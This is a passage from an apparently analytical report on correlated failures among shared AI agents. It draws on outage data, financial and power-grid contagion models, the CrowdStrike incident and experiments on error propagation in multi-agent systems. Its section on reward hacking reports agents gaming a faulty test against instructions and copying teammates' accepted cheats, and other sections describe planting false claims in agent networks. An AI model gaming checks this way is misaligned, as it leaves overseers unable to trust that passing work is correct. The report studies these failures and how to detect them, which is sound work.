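Anthropic's disruptions were more frequent than OpenAI's but shorter, and each company had some disruption during 5 to 6% of the period. Most of these incidents probably affected only one model or feature, so the figures overstate how often a typical agent would have stopped. The figures also come largely from what the companies chose to publish, so Google's low count could reflect better reliability, less reporting or both.

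We can use the same figures to estimate how much overlap to expect by chance. If disruptions at Anthropic and OpenAI were independent, they would have coincided for about 838 × 887 ÷ 15,600, or 48 hours, in the 15,600-hour period. About 27 pairs of incidents would have overlapped, more than one a month. An overlap between Claude and ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence of a common cause, although 3 September was more unusual because it involved three companies and many products.

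Wu has released the registry, so anyone can check how long the two companies' outages actually overlapped and compare that with the 48 hours expected by chance. A much longer overlap would suggest common causes, but the comparison should allow for the time of day. If both companies' systems fail more often when American offices are busy, their outages will overlap for more than 48 hours even if they share no component.

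*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents by cause into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft and found that infrastructure was the main cause in its language-model services. That study covers only one company, but it supports tracing dependencies below the model, since two agents with different models can still run on the same infrastructure.

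### What status pages and user reports can show

Most of this evidence begins with a company's own status page. A typical entry gives the times and the affected products but not the cause. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026), for example, records a 48-minute incident on 21 July that affected five products, without giving a cause. OpenAI's *Elevated errors in ChatGPT conversations for Free and Go plans* states that the company's availability figures are averages across all customers and models, so one customer's experience may differ. Such pages show a delegator when a company acknowledged a problem, but they rarely reveal a shared supplier.

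Status pages can also omit failures. Linington, a journalist at Notebookcheck, reported that ChatGPT users could not see replies while OpenAI's status page listed the service as fully operational. OpenAI later attributed what was probably the same fault to misconfigured attack protection, which had stopped parts of the website from loading. Up to 20% of page loads showed no replies over about three hours in September 2025. Some customers may still have problems after an accurate notice of recovery. After the errors of 3 September, OpenAI marked the incident resolved but warned that some people who controlled its coding tool remotely might have to pair their phones again.

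Users sometimes report a failure before the provider does. IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) dates the first complaints on 3 September to 16 minutes before OpenAI's notice. That would put the start of the failure at about 14:27, earlier than the time OpenAI gave. But user reports depend on who is awake. Talluri and colleagues describe a July 2020 failure at the code-hosting service GitHub, which began in the late evening in America and early morning in Europe. GitHub started investigating at 4:06 UTC and had found the cause by 5:53, before users began to complain. Across their data, user reports matched the major failures on companies' status pages fairly well but overlapped little with the full list of failures on those pages.

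Complaints also don't prove that a service failed. Some people reported trouble with Google's Gemini on 3 September, but Google didn't confirm a problem and its service history showed no incident.

Outage totals depend heavily on what a tracker counts. Pingoru's *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026) found an open incident during 392 of the 720 hours in June 2026, or 54% of the month. Another version of the same page totals only 39 hours and 21 minutes of downtime since late January. The 392 hours include every hour in which any incident remained open, however minor. OpenAI's own times put the 3 September outage at 34 minutes, which would fall below Wu's one-hour threshold, while IsDown lists about two hours.

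Delegators can avoid much of this uncertainty by keeping their own logs. The building firm could send both contract agents a short test clause every few minutes and record whether each one answered, how long it took and whether the answer was right. If even one outage stopped both agents, the firm would have enough reason to recheck the map for the layer they share.

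## Work out how an outage spreads, using models from finance and infrastructure

The building firm's map shows which of its agents could stop together, but an outage can also harm people who never used those agents, such as the steel supplier waiting for a signature. When the contract agent stops, its other delegators send their contracts to rival agents, which may not have the capacity to handle them. Some delegators may also lose confidence in agents that resemble the failed one and abandon them, even though they still work. Economists and physicists have modeled how failures spread in these ways through banks, power grids and computer networks.

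### Waiting for work that doesn't arrive

A bank whose borrowers default may be unable to repay its own lenders, much as the building firm can't send the supplier a signed contract until it has the review. Allen and Gale (2000), in *Financial Contagion*, modelled four regions in which some bank customers want their money early and others late. The banks keep cash for early withdrawals and invest the rest in long-term assets that lose value if sold early. They also hold deposits with banks in other regions, so banks in a region with unusually many early withdrawals can draw on their deposits in a region with few.

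These deposits move cash between regions but don't create any. If customers as a whole want to withdraw more cash than the banks hold, some banks have to sell investments at a loss. When every region has deposits in every other, each sells a little and the crisis need not spread. When each region has deposits only in its neighbours, the neighbours of the region in crisis take most of the loss and may fail too. Banks further away could help, but they have no reason to sell anything until the crisis reaches them.

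Delegators' buffer against an outage is spare time and staff instead of cash. A firm that normally finishes a day early can tolerate a review that arrives a day late. Firms can also lend each other staff if their troubles come at different times, but not if they all lose the same agent on the same day, because then none of them has staff to lend.

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, found how large a loss must be before dense links between banks stop helping. In their model, each of n banks earns a and owes v to outsiders, such as depositors and employees, who are paid first, leaving a − v to cover losses elsewhere. The banks also owe one another large sums. The safest arrangement is for every bank to owe all the others equally, as long as a single bank's loss stays below n(a − v), the banks' combined spare money. Above that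 threshold, the same arrangement is among the most dangerous.

The table applies this to ten banks that each have £1 million to spare, so the threshold is £10 million. It shows how many banks fail, including those that suffer the original loss.

| Original loss | Every bank owes all the others equally | Each bank owes only the next one, in a ring | Two separate groups of five, with equal debts inside each |
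|---|---|---|---|
| One bank loses £5.5 million | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| One bank loses £12 million | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Five banks lose £3 million each | 10 | 10 | 5, 6 or 10, depending on which banks lose money |

A bank that loses £5.5 million uses its own £1 million and is £4.5 million short. If it owes the other nine equally, each loses £0.5 million and survives. In the ring, one lender takes the whole £4.5 million loss, covers £1 million and passes on £3.5 million. Three more banks fail after that lender before the loss is small enough to absorb.

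A £12 million loss is more than all ten banks can cover, so they all fail if they are densely linked. Splitting them into separate groups limits the failures to five banks, because the first bank's depositors bear whatever its group can't cover. But separation does harm when the loss is £5.5 million, because the five banks in the group have only £5 million between them.

An outage at a shared agent most resembles the bottom row, because it hits many delegators at once. When p banks suffer a loss, the threshold for each loss falls to n(a − v)/p, which is £2 million in this example. A group of firms that could easily absorb one member's large loss may not cope when half of them suffer smaller losses at the same time.

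Dense links also make widespread failure rarer, which can hide the danger. Gai and Kapadia (2010), in *Contagion in financial networks*, called this "robust-yet-fragile". Each bank in their simulations lends 20% of its assets to other banks, divided equally among its borrowers, and has a capital buffer worth 4% of its assets, so it can absorb the loss of a fifth of those loans. A bank with four borrowers fails if one defaults, because it loses a quarter of the loans. A bank with eight borrowers survives one default but not two.

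Gai and Kapadia simulated 1,000 such banks and made one fail at random, running 1,000 trials for each average number of borrowers per bank. When banks had slightly fewer than four borrowers on average, the failure spread to more than 5% of them in about 80% of trials. With more than eight, it spread that far in at most five of the 1,000 trials, but in each of those every bank failed. Having more borrowers protected a bank from a single default, but also made it more likely that two of its borrowers would fail.

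A delegator with eight suppliers may look safe if it can manage without any one of them. But if two of the suppliers use the same contract agent, a single fault can remove both at once. The delegator can't predict how it would cope with this from its history of handling one late supplier at a time. Gai and Kapadia similarly argue that banks' resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 was not a reliable guide to the future.

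Harmonic distance, a measure Acemoglu and colleagues propose for banks, is a better guide than an agent's customer count to how far its failure would spread through waiting. The measure uses a random walk that starts at one bank and repeatedly moves to a borrower of the current bank, with probability proportional to how much that borrower owes it. The harmonic distance from the starting bank to another is the average number of steps needed to reach it. If a bank suffers a large enough loss, every bank within a certain harmonic distance of it fails.

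Someone assessing agents could do the same calculation with tasks, stepping from each firm to a supplier in proportion to how much of the firm's work depends on that supplier. An agent with ten customers may be closer to everyone else than an agent with a thousand, if the ten prepare permits and contracts that hundreds of other firms need and nobody waits for what the thousand produce.

### Overloading the agents that still run

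An outage can also reach agents that share no dependency with the failed one. Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, studied networks in which every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest route. A node's load is the number of these routes that pass through it. Its capacity is (1 + α) times its normal load, so α is its headroom as a fraction of that load. When a node fails, traffic shifts to new routes, and any node whose new load exceeds its capacity also fails. This repeats until no remaining node is overloaded.

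In networks of about 5,000 nodes, where a few had far more links than the rest, 20% spare capacity at each node gave little protection. Removing a single node with one of the highest loads affected more than 3,000 others. Even when every node could carry twice its normal load, the largest connected part of the network shrank by more than a fifth. Uneven loads caused these cascades. When every node had exactly three links, no cascade occurred, even with only 5% spare capacity.

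Removing a node at random rarely caused a cascade, because most nodes carried very little load. This is less reassuring for AI providers, because in a market with three or four large providers and without many small ones, almost any failure removes a heavily loaded node.

AI requests don't have to follow the shortest route through a network, so a simpler calculation fits them better. Suppose three providers carry 50, 30 and 20 units of work a day, and each can handle 30% more than that, giving capacities of 65, 39 and 26 units. If the largest fails, its 50 units move to the other two in proportion to the work they already have, adding 30 to the second and 20 to the third. Their loads rise to 60 and 40 units, which exceed their capacities, so they fail too and all the work stops.

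To find how much headroom would have prevented this, let s be the failed provider's share of all work. The surviving providers normally carry 1 − s and must take on a further s. If they split the extra work in proportion to their normal loads, each survivor's load rises by a fraction s/(1 − s), so it needs that much headroom.

| Share of work at the failed provider | Headroom that each survivor needs |
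|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |

By the same formula, providers with headroom h can absorb the loss of up to h/(1 + h) of the market, so 30% headroom covers a loss of 23%. In the example, the market can survive the failure of the smallest provider but not of either of the other two.

By this formula, the market figures given earlier mean that the other providers would need a lot of headroom. If the leading provider has 40% of business use, as Aigazine reported for Anthropic, the others need 67% headroom. If it has 56% of large companies' spending, as a16z reported for OpenAI, they need 127%. Shares of use and spending only roughly approximate shares of computing load, and a provider's headroom varies with the time of day, so a regulator would need providers' own figures for their busiest hours.

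These numbers are minimums, because delegators may not spread themselves in proportion. Suppose the 20-unit provider fails and all its customers choose the market leader because of its record. The leader then faces 70 units of demand with a capacity of 65, although it had enough headroom according to the formula. If the leader also fails, the last provider faces 100 units and can handle only 39. The first-day crowding in the freight simulation makes this plausible.

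A provider can avoid collapsing by refusing work it can't handle. In the original example, the two surviving providers would then complete 65 of the 100 units, leaving 35 undone instead of 100. This makes refusing excess work about as valuable as adding a lot of hardware. It works only if refusing a request takes little computing power and customers' programs don't keep resending it.

### Popular agents and circular dependencies

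A market can survive hundreds of small failures and still be vulnerable to a single large one. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, built networks of 10,000 nodes by adding one node at a time, with each new node more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This is the same feedback as in the urn model of reputation, and it produces a few hubs with very many links.

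When Albert and colleagues removed 5% of a network's nodes at random, the average number of steps between the remaining nodes didn't change. When they instead removed the 5% with the most links, that average doubled. On a map of the internet, removing 2.5% of the nodes at random had no effect on the average, but removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled it.

As with these networks, we can learn almost nothing from frequent, harmless failures of little-used AI agents about what happens when the most popular one stops. The percentages don't carry over, though, because a message can take a longer route around a missing node, but a contract can't get a review if nobody else offers one. Albert and colleagues also removed hundreds of hubs, whereas Motter and Lai showed that losing one can be enough to start a cascade of failures when its load shifts to other nodes.

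An outage can be worse when two networks depend on each other. For example, a power station needs computers to control it, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks in which each node relies on one node in the other. A node stops working if its partner fails or if it loses its connection to the main part of its own network. Each round of failures in one network can therefore cause another round in the other.

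If links are random and each node has four on average, a single network keeps a large connected part until 75% of its nodes have gone. A pair of interdependent networks collapses after losing only 39%. At that point, the share of all nodes still working together drops from about 31% to practically zero. According to *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), the main difference is that isolated networks decline gradually while interdependent ones can collapse abruptly.

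Hubs also lose their protective role, because a hub in one network may rely on a poorly connected node in the other. The most popular contract agent might depend on a small, little-known login service. Dependencies can also be circular. A cloud company may use an agent to diagnose faults in its data centres while running that agent in one of them. A fault there would then disable the tool the company needs to repair it.

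Buldyrev and colleagues assume that no node has a substitute for its partner, so their figures describe a bad case. Engineers who can repair the data centre by hand would break the circular dependency. To find such dependencies, a firm can look on its map for a supplier that appears twice in the same chain, then check whether that supplier can recover without the agent.

### The 2003 blackout and the CrowdStrike update

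On 14 August 2003, power lines failed in Ohio and their load moved to other lines, many of which then disconnected. *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004) describes the resulting blackout as the largest in North American history. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003), it began a few minutes after 4 pm and affected an area of eight US states and Ontario with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of load. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

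This is the overload channel on a very large scale. A single failure may be enough to set it off. In Motter and Lai's simulation of the western United States grid, removing one heavily loaded node cut the largest connected part of the grid to less than half its size, even when every node could carry double its normal load. Ontario also ran short of capacity after the cascade had stopped. An AI provider returning from an outage may likewise have to ration access until it has worked through the backlog.

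A closer parallel for a shared agent is the failure of CrowdStrike's security software on 19 July 2024. Companies give this software, called Falcon, deep access to the operating system so that it can detect attacks. That morning CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update, and Windows computers that received it crashed. Mac and Linux computers kept working. In its *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024), CrowdStrike attributed the failure to a defect in a single content update and said that it was not a cyberattack.

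Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices* (2024) reports Microsoft's estimate that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of those running Windows. Microsoft explained that the effects were so broad because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Agent B in the earlier example was dangerous for the same reason, despite its small market share.

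Millions of computers failed on the same morning because they all trusted the same supplier and accepted the same update. This was a common-cause failure rather than a cascade, since no computer had to overload another. The cascade began afterwards, when people had to wait for the companies whose computers had crashed. Spare capacity elsewhere would not have prevented the crashes, but sending the update to a small group of customers first could have limited them.

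CrowdStrike had a fix ready the same day, but many computers couldn't receive it automatically. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reported that administrators had to apply the workaround to each computer by hand unless they could automate it. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. The Center for Internet Security's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* (2024) records that CrowdStrike stopped sending updates of this type and planned to resume on 7 August, nearly three weeks after the outage.

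An agent that runs on its operator's computers would be easier to repair, because the operator can restore the old version for everyone at once. An agent installed on each customer's machines, with permission to change files and settings, could leave customers repairing those machines one by one, as many of CrowdStrike's had to.

### Leaving agents that still work

Depositors can ruin a sound bank by expecting it to fail. A bank with 100 depositors of £1 each might keep £40 in cash and invest the other £60, which would fetch only £30 if sold immediately. If 40 depositors ask for their money, the bank pays them from its cash and the others can wait for the investments to mature. If all 100 ask, it can raise only £70, so the last 30 get nothing. Anyone who expects the others to withdraw should therefore hurry to withdraw too, even if the investments are good. Allen and Gale credit Diamond and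 Dybvig (1983), among others, with the modern version of this theory.

Delegators have no reason to rush away from a working agent in this way, because when some leave, the rest usually get faster service. But they may have reason to rush to the alternatives, where capacity goes to whoever arrives first. A delegator who expects a popular provider to fail could book capacity with another, and if many do so, they can book all of that provider's capacity before the outage begins.

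Depositors with incomplete information may also take a crisis in one region as a sign of trouble in another, and their withdrawals can then cause the crisis they feared. Allen and Gale left this possibility out of their model. Hasman and Samartín built a model in which depositors can pay to learn more about their banks. In their model, information gathering spreads the crisis, along with economic weakness and incomplete links between banks, and the crisis can reach places that seem economically stronger.

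The equivalent for AI agents would be a failure at one contract agent that makes delegators abandon others with a similar design. The market could then need much more headroom. If the 50-unit provider fails and the 30-unit provider's customers also leave, the remaining provider would have to take on 80 units in addition to its own 20. It would need 400% headroom, even though only half of the market's work was with the provider that failed.

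Evidence for this channel is much weaker than for waiting or overload. Tomašev and colleagues note that people can quickly lose trust in automation after an unexpected error. In Chen's escape games, some models directed more of their checks at a partner that had just failed twice in a row. Both findings concern trust in the system that failed, so they don't show how far delegators would lose trust in similar systems.

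Leaving a similar agent can also be the right decision. If a faulty model caused the first failure, any agent on the same model may soon fail too. If the cause was a broken database that only one agent used, delegators have no reason to leave the others. Delegators who have mapped their agents' dependencies can tell these cases apart if the failed agent's operator quickly says which layer broke. A notice that mentions only an "infrastructure issue", as Anthropic's explanation did on 3 September, doesn't give them enough information to do so.

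### Where AI agents differ from banks and power grids

Agents have no balance sheets, and a late review differs from a debt because the delay isn't divided among the delegators waiting for it. When a bank is £4.5 million short, its nine lenders can share the loss at £500,000 each, but when an agent is a day late for nine delegators, each of them may be delayed by a whole day. This weakens the argument that more links make small failures harmless.

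More links still help if they are alternative ways of getting the same thing. A firm that splits its contracts evenly among five independent agents loses only a fifth of its reviews when one stops. But if a project needs a contract, a permit and a delivery, it stalls when any one of them is missing. If each input fails independently on 1% of days, a project that needs three is missing something on about 3% of days, and one that needs ten on almost 10%. When tasks need all their inputs, even small failures spread along dense links.

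The other results on waiting depend less on debt. Any group of firms has limited spare time and staff, many simultaneous failures use these up faster than one, and dividing firms into separate groups can keep a large failure from reaching all of them. A market operator can use these conclusions without assuming that an agent behaves like a bank, but it should replace the money in the model with the hours of delay each firm can tolerate.

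Operators can also copy software and return to an earlier version, which they can't do with a burnt-out power transformer. This shortens many outages. On 3 September, OpenAI fixed its routing error in about half an hour. If every firm waiting for a review can tolerate an hour's delay, a half-hour outage doesn't spread any further. Waiting is therefore dangerous mostly during long outages, including those that engineers can't reverse, such as the 19-day withdrawal of Fable 5, which restoring an older version would not have ended.

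Quick repairs give less protection against overload, because programs can switch to another provider within seconds. The remaining providers may reach capacity before the failed provider's engineers have found the fault. Restoring an old version also doesn't undo what an agent has already done. Tomašev and colleagues give financial trades, deleted databases and external emails as examples of irreversible actions. If the contract agent signs a contract before it stops, the building firm may have to honour it.

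The headroom formula carries over well to AI because each running copy of an agent needs computing power, and spare computing power is scarce. For example, Anthropic's lease of all of Colossus 1 leaves no capacity there for another company's emergency. Delegators are therefore wrong to assume that an agent can always handle more customers just because its software is quick to copy.

Its assumption that an overloaded provider stops completely is less realistic. The provider may instead switch to a smaller or less precise model, one of the unannounced changes listed in *FailureAtlas*. Answers would then arrive on time, but some would be worse, and delegators might not notice.

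Some of an AI agent's work can wait, whereas a power grid has to match supply and demand from moment to moment. If only a fraction u of the failed provider's work is urgent, the survivors need headroom of u·s/(1 − s). When the 50-unit provider in the example fails and 30% of its work is urgent, 15 units move instead of 50. Nine go to the 30-unit provider and six to the 20-unit one, bringing their loads to 39 and 26 units. These are exactly their capacities, so the 30% headroom that was far too small when all 50 units moved is just enough.

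The other 35 units still have to be done. After a one-day outage, the three providers together have 30 units of spare capacity a day, so they could clear the backlog in just over a day. If the failed provider had to clear it alone, with 15 units to spare, it would need more than two days, and some work that could wait on the first day would become urgent by the third. Delegators can help by giving each task a deadline when they submit it. Otherwise, a provider short of capacity can't tell whether to postpone the building firm's steel contract or a routine review that nobody needs until next week.

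## Follow a wrong answer through the agents that rely on it

When an agent stops working, its delegators notice and look for another while engineers repair it. But if a faulty update leaves the contract agent misreading liability caps, as in the earlier example, nothing prompts them to switch. The error keeps doing harm until someone compares an answer with a fact from outside the system, such as the wording of the contract, and by then delegators may have signed hundreds of bad contracts.

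AI agents often fail in this way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Of those runs, 72 ended with a wrong output and 23 with no answer. The median error passed through five recorded steps between its origin and the first visible symptom.

### How one misread clause becomes a loan

Suppose a bank is deciding whether to lend the building firm £1.5 million for steel. The bank's agent, A, asks the firm's purchasing agent, B, whether the order is safe. B relies on the shared contract agent, C. The contract caps the supplier's liability at £200,000, but C reports a cap of £2 million. Because £2 million is more than the order is worth, B tells A that the supplier would cover any loss, and A approves the loan. A couldn't find the mistake by rereading B's message, because the message contains no figure to compare with the contract.

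Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured how errors become harder to detect as agents pass them on. They built a chain of four agents that extracted figures from company filings, calculated changes, wrote a report and reviewed it. They altered 346 figures after the first step. In one example, a false figure for Boeing's costs led to a calculated increase of 8.3%, which the writing agent attributed to supply-chain disruption. GPT-4o, looking for suspicious claims without access to the filings, flagged 72.0% of the false figures in the first agent's output but only 50.9% in the final report.

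B could send A a digitally signed report saying that C had reviewed the contract. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the text. B's signature would prove that someone with B's key signed this exact statement. If B also passed on a review signed by C, A could confirm that the £2 million figure came from C and that B hadn't altered it.

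Neither signature proves that the £2 million cap matches the contract, so someone has to read the clause to check. B can sign a statement that it checked C's work even if it checked only the format, or nothing at all. The signed report is still useful because it makes B answerable for its statement and shows A that the loan depends on C.

A might ask for a second opinion from an insurer's agent that also uses C. Both agents pass on C's answer, so if C gets 2% of its reviews wrong, both agents are wrong 2% of the time. Two agents that made independent errors at that rate would both be wrong only 0.04% of the time. A would see two signed reports that agree and could easily take the second as confirmation.

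### When copies look like confirmation

Some language models make this mistake. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models on false claims about invented people, so the models could judge the claims only from the news reports supplied. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports from different outlets | The same three, with a note that they share one source |
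|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The rise in acceptance from one report to three could be due to chance for the two Gemini models, and Flash accepted almost any claim after a single report. For the smaller models, the number of different outlets mattered. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Three agents repeating C's answer would mislead a delegator using such a model more easily than C repeating it three times.

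The note worked completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so telling an agent where its reports come from can solve the problem if the model uses that information. Newer models may use it more reliably. But adding a vote or a judge is not enough. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read the same feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

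### Errors at the centre and at the edge

A shared agent's errors can be especially damaging because it supplies many other agents. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Spark to Fire* by planting a false claim in teams of agents where a central supervisor exchanged messages with workers. They built the teams with two popular software frameworks. The claim reached every agent in both frameworks when it started with the supervisor, but 15.9% of agents in one and 9.7% in the other when it started with a worker.

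Xie and colleagues also planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in teams built with six frameworks. With five of the frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams that included a reviewer. In their model of the spread, an agent picks up the error from each agent it hears from with probability β per round, and an agent that holds the error drops it with probability δ per round. If every agent hears from k others, the number holding the error initially grows when βk is greater than δ. For teams in which everyone talked to everyone, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. Even if each agent had heard from only one other, agents would have had to drop the error about 15 times as often to stop this growth.

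Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, compared five network shapes, each with five agents. The agents predicted people's incomes, whether offenders would reoffend and whether patients would return to hospital. The researchers replaced some agents' answers with biased ones that were always "true" for men and "false" for women, then compared the other decisions with those from an undisturbed run. With the model Qwen3-8B, the results were:

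| Network | Answers replaced | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| One central agent, four around it | The central agent's | About 27% of the outer agents' decisions |
| One central agent, four around it | One to three outer agents' | Almost none of the central agent's final decisions |
| One central agent, four around it | All four outer agents' | About 13.5% of the central agent's final decisions |
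| Chain | The first or second agent's | 25% to 32% of the next agent's decisions |
| Everyone connected | One to three agents' | Few |
| Everyone connected | Four agents' | Up to about 12% of decisions across the network |

The difference probably arose because the outer agents received answers only from the central agent, while the central agent could compare a corrupted answer with others. Like the outer agents, delegators who rely on a single shared agent are in the worse position. However, the experiment tested deliberate bias rather than factual mistakes, and results varied by model. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, for example, tended to move away from the biased answers when it worked in a chain.

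The evidence conflicts on which network shapes are safest. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) used 500 questions that a fully connected group had answered correctly. When the researchers instructed one agent to answer wrongly, the group's final answer changed most often in dense networks. Removing links until only a chain remained reduced the effect by up to 19%. In *Corrupting Ties*, however, dense networks were among the safest and chains were among the worst.

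One possible explanation is that Chataigner and colleagues replaced an agent's answer in a single round and then let it answer normally, so the other agents could pull it back. An agent with altered instructions keeps giving wrong answers to every agent it is linked to. A faulty update to a shared agent is more like the altered instructions. Measures based on network shape are also poor predictors of how far a change will spread. *ValueFlow* (2026) tested one that combined the number of agents a change could reach with how easily each agent was influenced, and it explained only about 12% of the variation. An operator should therefore test its own network by planting a harmless error at the shared agent, instead of assuming that more or fewer links will make it safe.

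### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can also pick up bad conduct from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code that simply produced the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

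When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Vaid then controlled what agents could see in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

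An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings worked much better before anyone had accepted the cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't say whether the cheat had passed, and 82% cheated when it was marked as accepted.

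Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On another problem, no agent copied the planted cheater, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

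These experiments are strong evidence that some agents follow colleagues who break rules and get away with it. If a shared agent cuts corners where other agents can see its methods, and delegators accept the results, the practice may spread to agents that used to behave well. But many delegators see only the finished work, so they have less to imitate.

The results are weak evidence about honest mistakes, and the 94% and 44% are not estimates of how often a factual error would spread. An agent that copies a cheat ignores an explicit instruction so that it can pass a test it would otherwise fail. An agent that repeats C's misreading of a liability clause gains nothing and doesn't know that anything is wrong. The planted claims of Xie and colleagues and the altered figures of Singh and Pawar are closer to that case.

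### Credit ratings before 2008

Investors made a similar mistake with credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely they are to pay on time. Before the financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into mortgage securities, then bundled parts of those securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Few investors could examine every loan, so many relied on a grade from one of three large agencies. Moody's, one of the three, rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's preliminary staff report, *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*.

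The official US inquiry, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, concluded in 2011 that the crisis could not have happened without the rating agencies. It found that investors relied on ratings, "often blindly", and that rules required some of them to use ratings. It blamed the failures at Moody's on flawed computer models, pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, the pursuit of market share, too few resources and a lack of public oversight. The three largest agencies doubled their combined revenue between 2002 and 2007, to more than $6 billion a year, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

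The errors ran in the same direction because the agencies had underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once, which made thousands of separate securities look safer than they were. The error then moved up a chain like the one from C to A. A CDO looked safe because the mortgage securities inside it had good ratings, and those securities looked safe because of assumptions about the loans. An investor who held 50 different securities with good ratings had far fewer than 50 independent judgements of their safety.

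The error came to light when borrowers stopped paying. On 10 July 2007, according to the Center for Public Integrity, Moody's downgraded $5.2 billion of mortgage bonds and its rival S&P put another $7.35 billion under review. As the downgrades continued, banks found that they could not sell bonds they had thought safe. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, count 36,346 portions of such securities that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had held the top rating. The correction was itself a shock because, within a few months, it reached everyone who had relied on the ratings.

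In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, McDaniel and Yoshizawa (2010) defended Moody's record before the Senate. They described ratings as opinions about relative risk, not guarantees or advice to buy. They said Moody's had warned about looser lending since 2003 and had demanded more protection against losses. For investors to lose money on top-rated subprime securities issued in 2006, more than half the loans would have had to default, with each recovering only half the home's value. They added that most regulators and other market participants had also failed to foresee how severe the downturn would be, and that the buyers were typically sophisticated institutions that did their own analysis.

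Part of this defence has support. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* summarises work by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig, who found that top-rated subprime securities did well compared with other parts of the market. Total losses on mortgage securities without government backing were below $350 billion by the end of 2013, about 6.5% of their value before the crisis. These findings make it less likely that wrong ratings on those securities were a main cause of the crisis, though the figures leave out CDOs. The number of downgrades therefore also overstates how many ratings were badly wrong.

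The claim that investors did their own analysis is harder to accept, given what the inquiry found. If most experts had the same blind spot, asking more of them would not have revealed it. Delegators of an AI agent have one advantage over these investors, which is that they usually pay for the review themselves, whereas the sellers of the bonds paid for the ratings.

### Check answers without counting votes

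If agreement can't reveal a shared error, delegators need to compare the agent's answers with something outside the system. They can do this by planting tasks with known answers among the agent's normal work. If C misreads every liability cap, a single planted contract with such a clause will reveal the fault on the day of the update. Rarer faults require more planted contracts. An operator needs 299 to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 1% of contracts, assuming the planted ones resemble the real work.

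Experts have to write these contracts and agree on the correct reviews, and running each one takes as many resources as a real task. The operator also has to keep adding new ones, because an agent or its developer may learn to recognise old ones. Planted tasks are best at finding faults that somebody has thought of. A test set written before 2007, for example, might well have left out a nationwide fall in house prices.

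Random audits check real work, so they can find faults that nobody expected. Suppose C reviews 1,000 contracts a day for 1,000 delegators and gets the 50 that have a liability cap wrong. If lawyers check a random 1% of the reviews against the contracts, C will produce an average of 100 wrong reviews before they catch one, which takes two days. Checking 2% would halve both figures.

This works only if delegators share what they find. A firm working alone that sends one contract a day and audits 1% of them would take an average of 2,000 days, more than five years, to catch the same fault. The marketplace operator is better placed to organise audits, but delegators must then let its lawyers read confidential contracts. If a careful check takes three hours, ten audits a day would need about four full-time lawyers.

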